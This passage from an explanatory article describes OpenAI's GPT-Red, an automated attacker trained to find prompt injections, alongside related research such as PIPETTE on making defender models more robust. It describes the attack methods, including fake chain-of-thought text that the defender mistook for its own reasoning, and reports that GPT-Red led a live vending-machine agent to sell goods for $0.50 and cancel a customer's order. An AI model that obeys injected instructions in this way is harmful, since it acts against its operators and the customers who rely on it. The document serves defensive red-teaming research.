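GPT-Red's attacks grew more elaborate during training. Early ones bluntly told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later ones included text written to resemble the defender's reasoning, and the defender treated this text as its own. OpenAI calls these fake chain-of-thought attacks.

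### Self-play against frozen attackers

OpenAI tested self-play in a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections, in which the attack sits in a chat message and conflicts with higher-priority instructions. Some defenders trained against a frozen language model that only followed written instructions. Others faced a frozen model that could also test its texts on the defender, and the rest used self-play, facing an attacker that trained alongside them. The self-play defenders improved fastest and were the most robust to attacks left out of training. All of these attackers were automatic, so the experiment doesn't show how a defender trained on human-written attacks would have done.

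The attacker's success rate rose and fell as the defender learned to resist one trick and the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, so the attacker was not forgetting what it had learned. OpenAI also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and they were more likely to repeat themselves, though OpenAI gives no figures for this.

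Even in self-play, training against a single defender often made the attacker repetitive, because it could settle on a narrow class of tricks. OpenAI therefore added defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack, so that a trick that beat one might fail on another. To test this approach, it trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggested that the attacker had adapted to each defender's particular weaknesses.

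### GPT-Red against people

In a comparison based on a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Indirect prompt injection hides the attack in material such as an email or a webpage. OpenAI recreated the competition, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones. Both the human and GPT-Red attacks targeted GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

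Part of GPT-Red's lead comes from trial and error. GPT-5.5, which had no special training in attacking, did about as well as people when it had to write one text without testing it, and much better when it could try texts on the defender. GPT-Red did better than GPT-5.5 with the same number of tries, so its training helped too. The people competed in the original event, while GPT-Red worked in OpenAI's copy of it, so skilled attackers with the same tools and time might do better than 13%.

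On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

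### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. The table gives the main results.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | a trained attacker | 95.9% resisted, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| New exercise on the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to the defender | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
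| Attacks and tasks left out of training | mostly GPT-Red | between 50% and 89% resisted |
| The 2025 competition's attacks | people | all resisted |

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the largest, but it measures resistance to a kind of attack that OpenAI already knew about. GPT-5.1 had learned to put the developer's instructions above a user's but had not trained on attacks from a strong automated attacker. The two models also differ in other ways, so GPT-Red may not explain the whole rise.

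The range of 50% to 89% is a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. On the hardest of these tests, nearly half of the attacks still worked, although labelling errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

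GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, which supports the claim that automatic examples are useful for training. However, those attacks are from 2025 and did not target GPT-5.6, so they are an easier test than new attacks.

Even a low success rate matters if an attacker can try often. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of stronger injections still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 tries, and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts on the same task are not independent, because attacks on some tasks may fail every time. OpenAI's exercise also left out the other safeguards in its products, so real attackers should succeed less often.

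OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 stayed as capable as before on ordinary tasks and didn't start refusing legitimate requests. It ran all of these tests itself, mostly with GPT-Red. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, and an attacker with different training might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses. The tests date from July 2026 and don't cover the models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.6.

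### Rewarding new tricks

Before GPT-Red, OpenAI had observed that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded attackers for varying their style and tactics. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) got two to six times as many successful prompts from untrained attackers by assigning them different characters and tactics.

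He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, measured how much repetition harms the defender. They ran two existing reinforcement-learned attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 tasks against two small open models, and then trained the models on the attacks that had worked. Supervised training teaches the model to act as it would have without the attack. Reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Finally, they attacked the trained models with three methods not used in training. The lower rows of the table give the highest success rate among these three methods on 40 new tasks. PIPETTE is also the name of their own attacker.

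| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of training tasks attacked successfully** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 27.3% | 41.1% |
| **Attack success after training on the results** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
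| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left the model much weaker. Attacks then succeeded on 19 of the 40 test tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) after training on RL-Hammer's attacks. The other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks, and one of them favours PISmith. A stronger attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger defender, but there is little evidence that it usually produces a weaker one.

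PISmith and RL-Hammer both have mechanisms to encourage variety, but these respond to the wording of an attack, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick. PIPETTE instead has a language model describe how each successful attack diverts the defender. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined, a few at a time, to reproduce each description. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a similar dictionary of strategies.

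Another language model then rates how fully the known strategies explain a new attack, which gives a score *E* between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is

success × (1 − *E*),

where success is 1 or 0. A successful attack earns nothing extra if the known strategies explain it fully, and 0.75 if *E* is 0.25. A failed attack earns nothing, so strange but useless text doesn't pay. The program regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit by alternating between tricks.

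PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender in all four settings. The variety of its attacks may not be the only reason, because PIPETTE also collected a larger number of successful attacks than the other methods. He et al. acknowledge that they have not compared the language model's ratings with human ones.

Making a model more robust can make it less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training and 15.5% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. He and colleagues address this by adjusting the reward for each word the defender writes, favouring words that are more probable when the defender is told to ignore the attack than when it is told to obey it. When trained with this method and PIPETTE's attacks, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

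The complete method also worked on larger models. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 92.5% to 10%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 50.5% to 49.5%. A small language model generated the attacks in these tests, with about 250 attempts per task, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

PIPETTE trains its attacker against the original model and then trains the defender, in a single pass without self-play. The attacker therefore can't find weaknesses that appear only once the defender has changed, whereas GPT-Red's training is designed to find them. Nobody has yet published a test that combines PIPETTE's reward with a defender that trains at the same time as the attacker.

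### What people still add

OpenAI warns that, despite its result against people, GPT-Red isn't better than them in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider. GPT-Red works within the settings that OpenAI builds, and its training so far has included relatively little on images, attacks spread over several messages, and attempts to obtain forbidden content. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside it.

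Perez and colleagues also found that 36% of the questions people wrote to provoke a chatbot were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from attacking models trained with reinforcement learning. The people and the models therefore exposed somewhat different failures, even where their success rates were similar.

The attacks also need human judges. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter reward model, human annotators counted 83% of the attacks as successful, but the language model Llama 405B counted only 24%. The researchers suggest that the attacks may have fooled Llama too.
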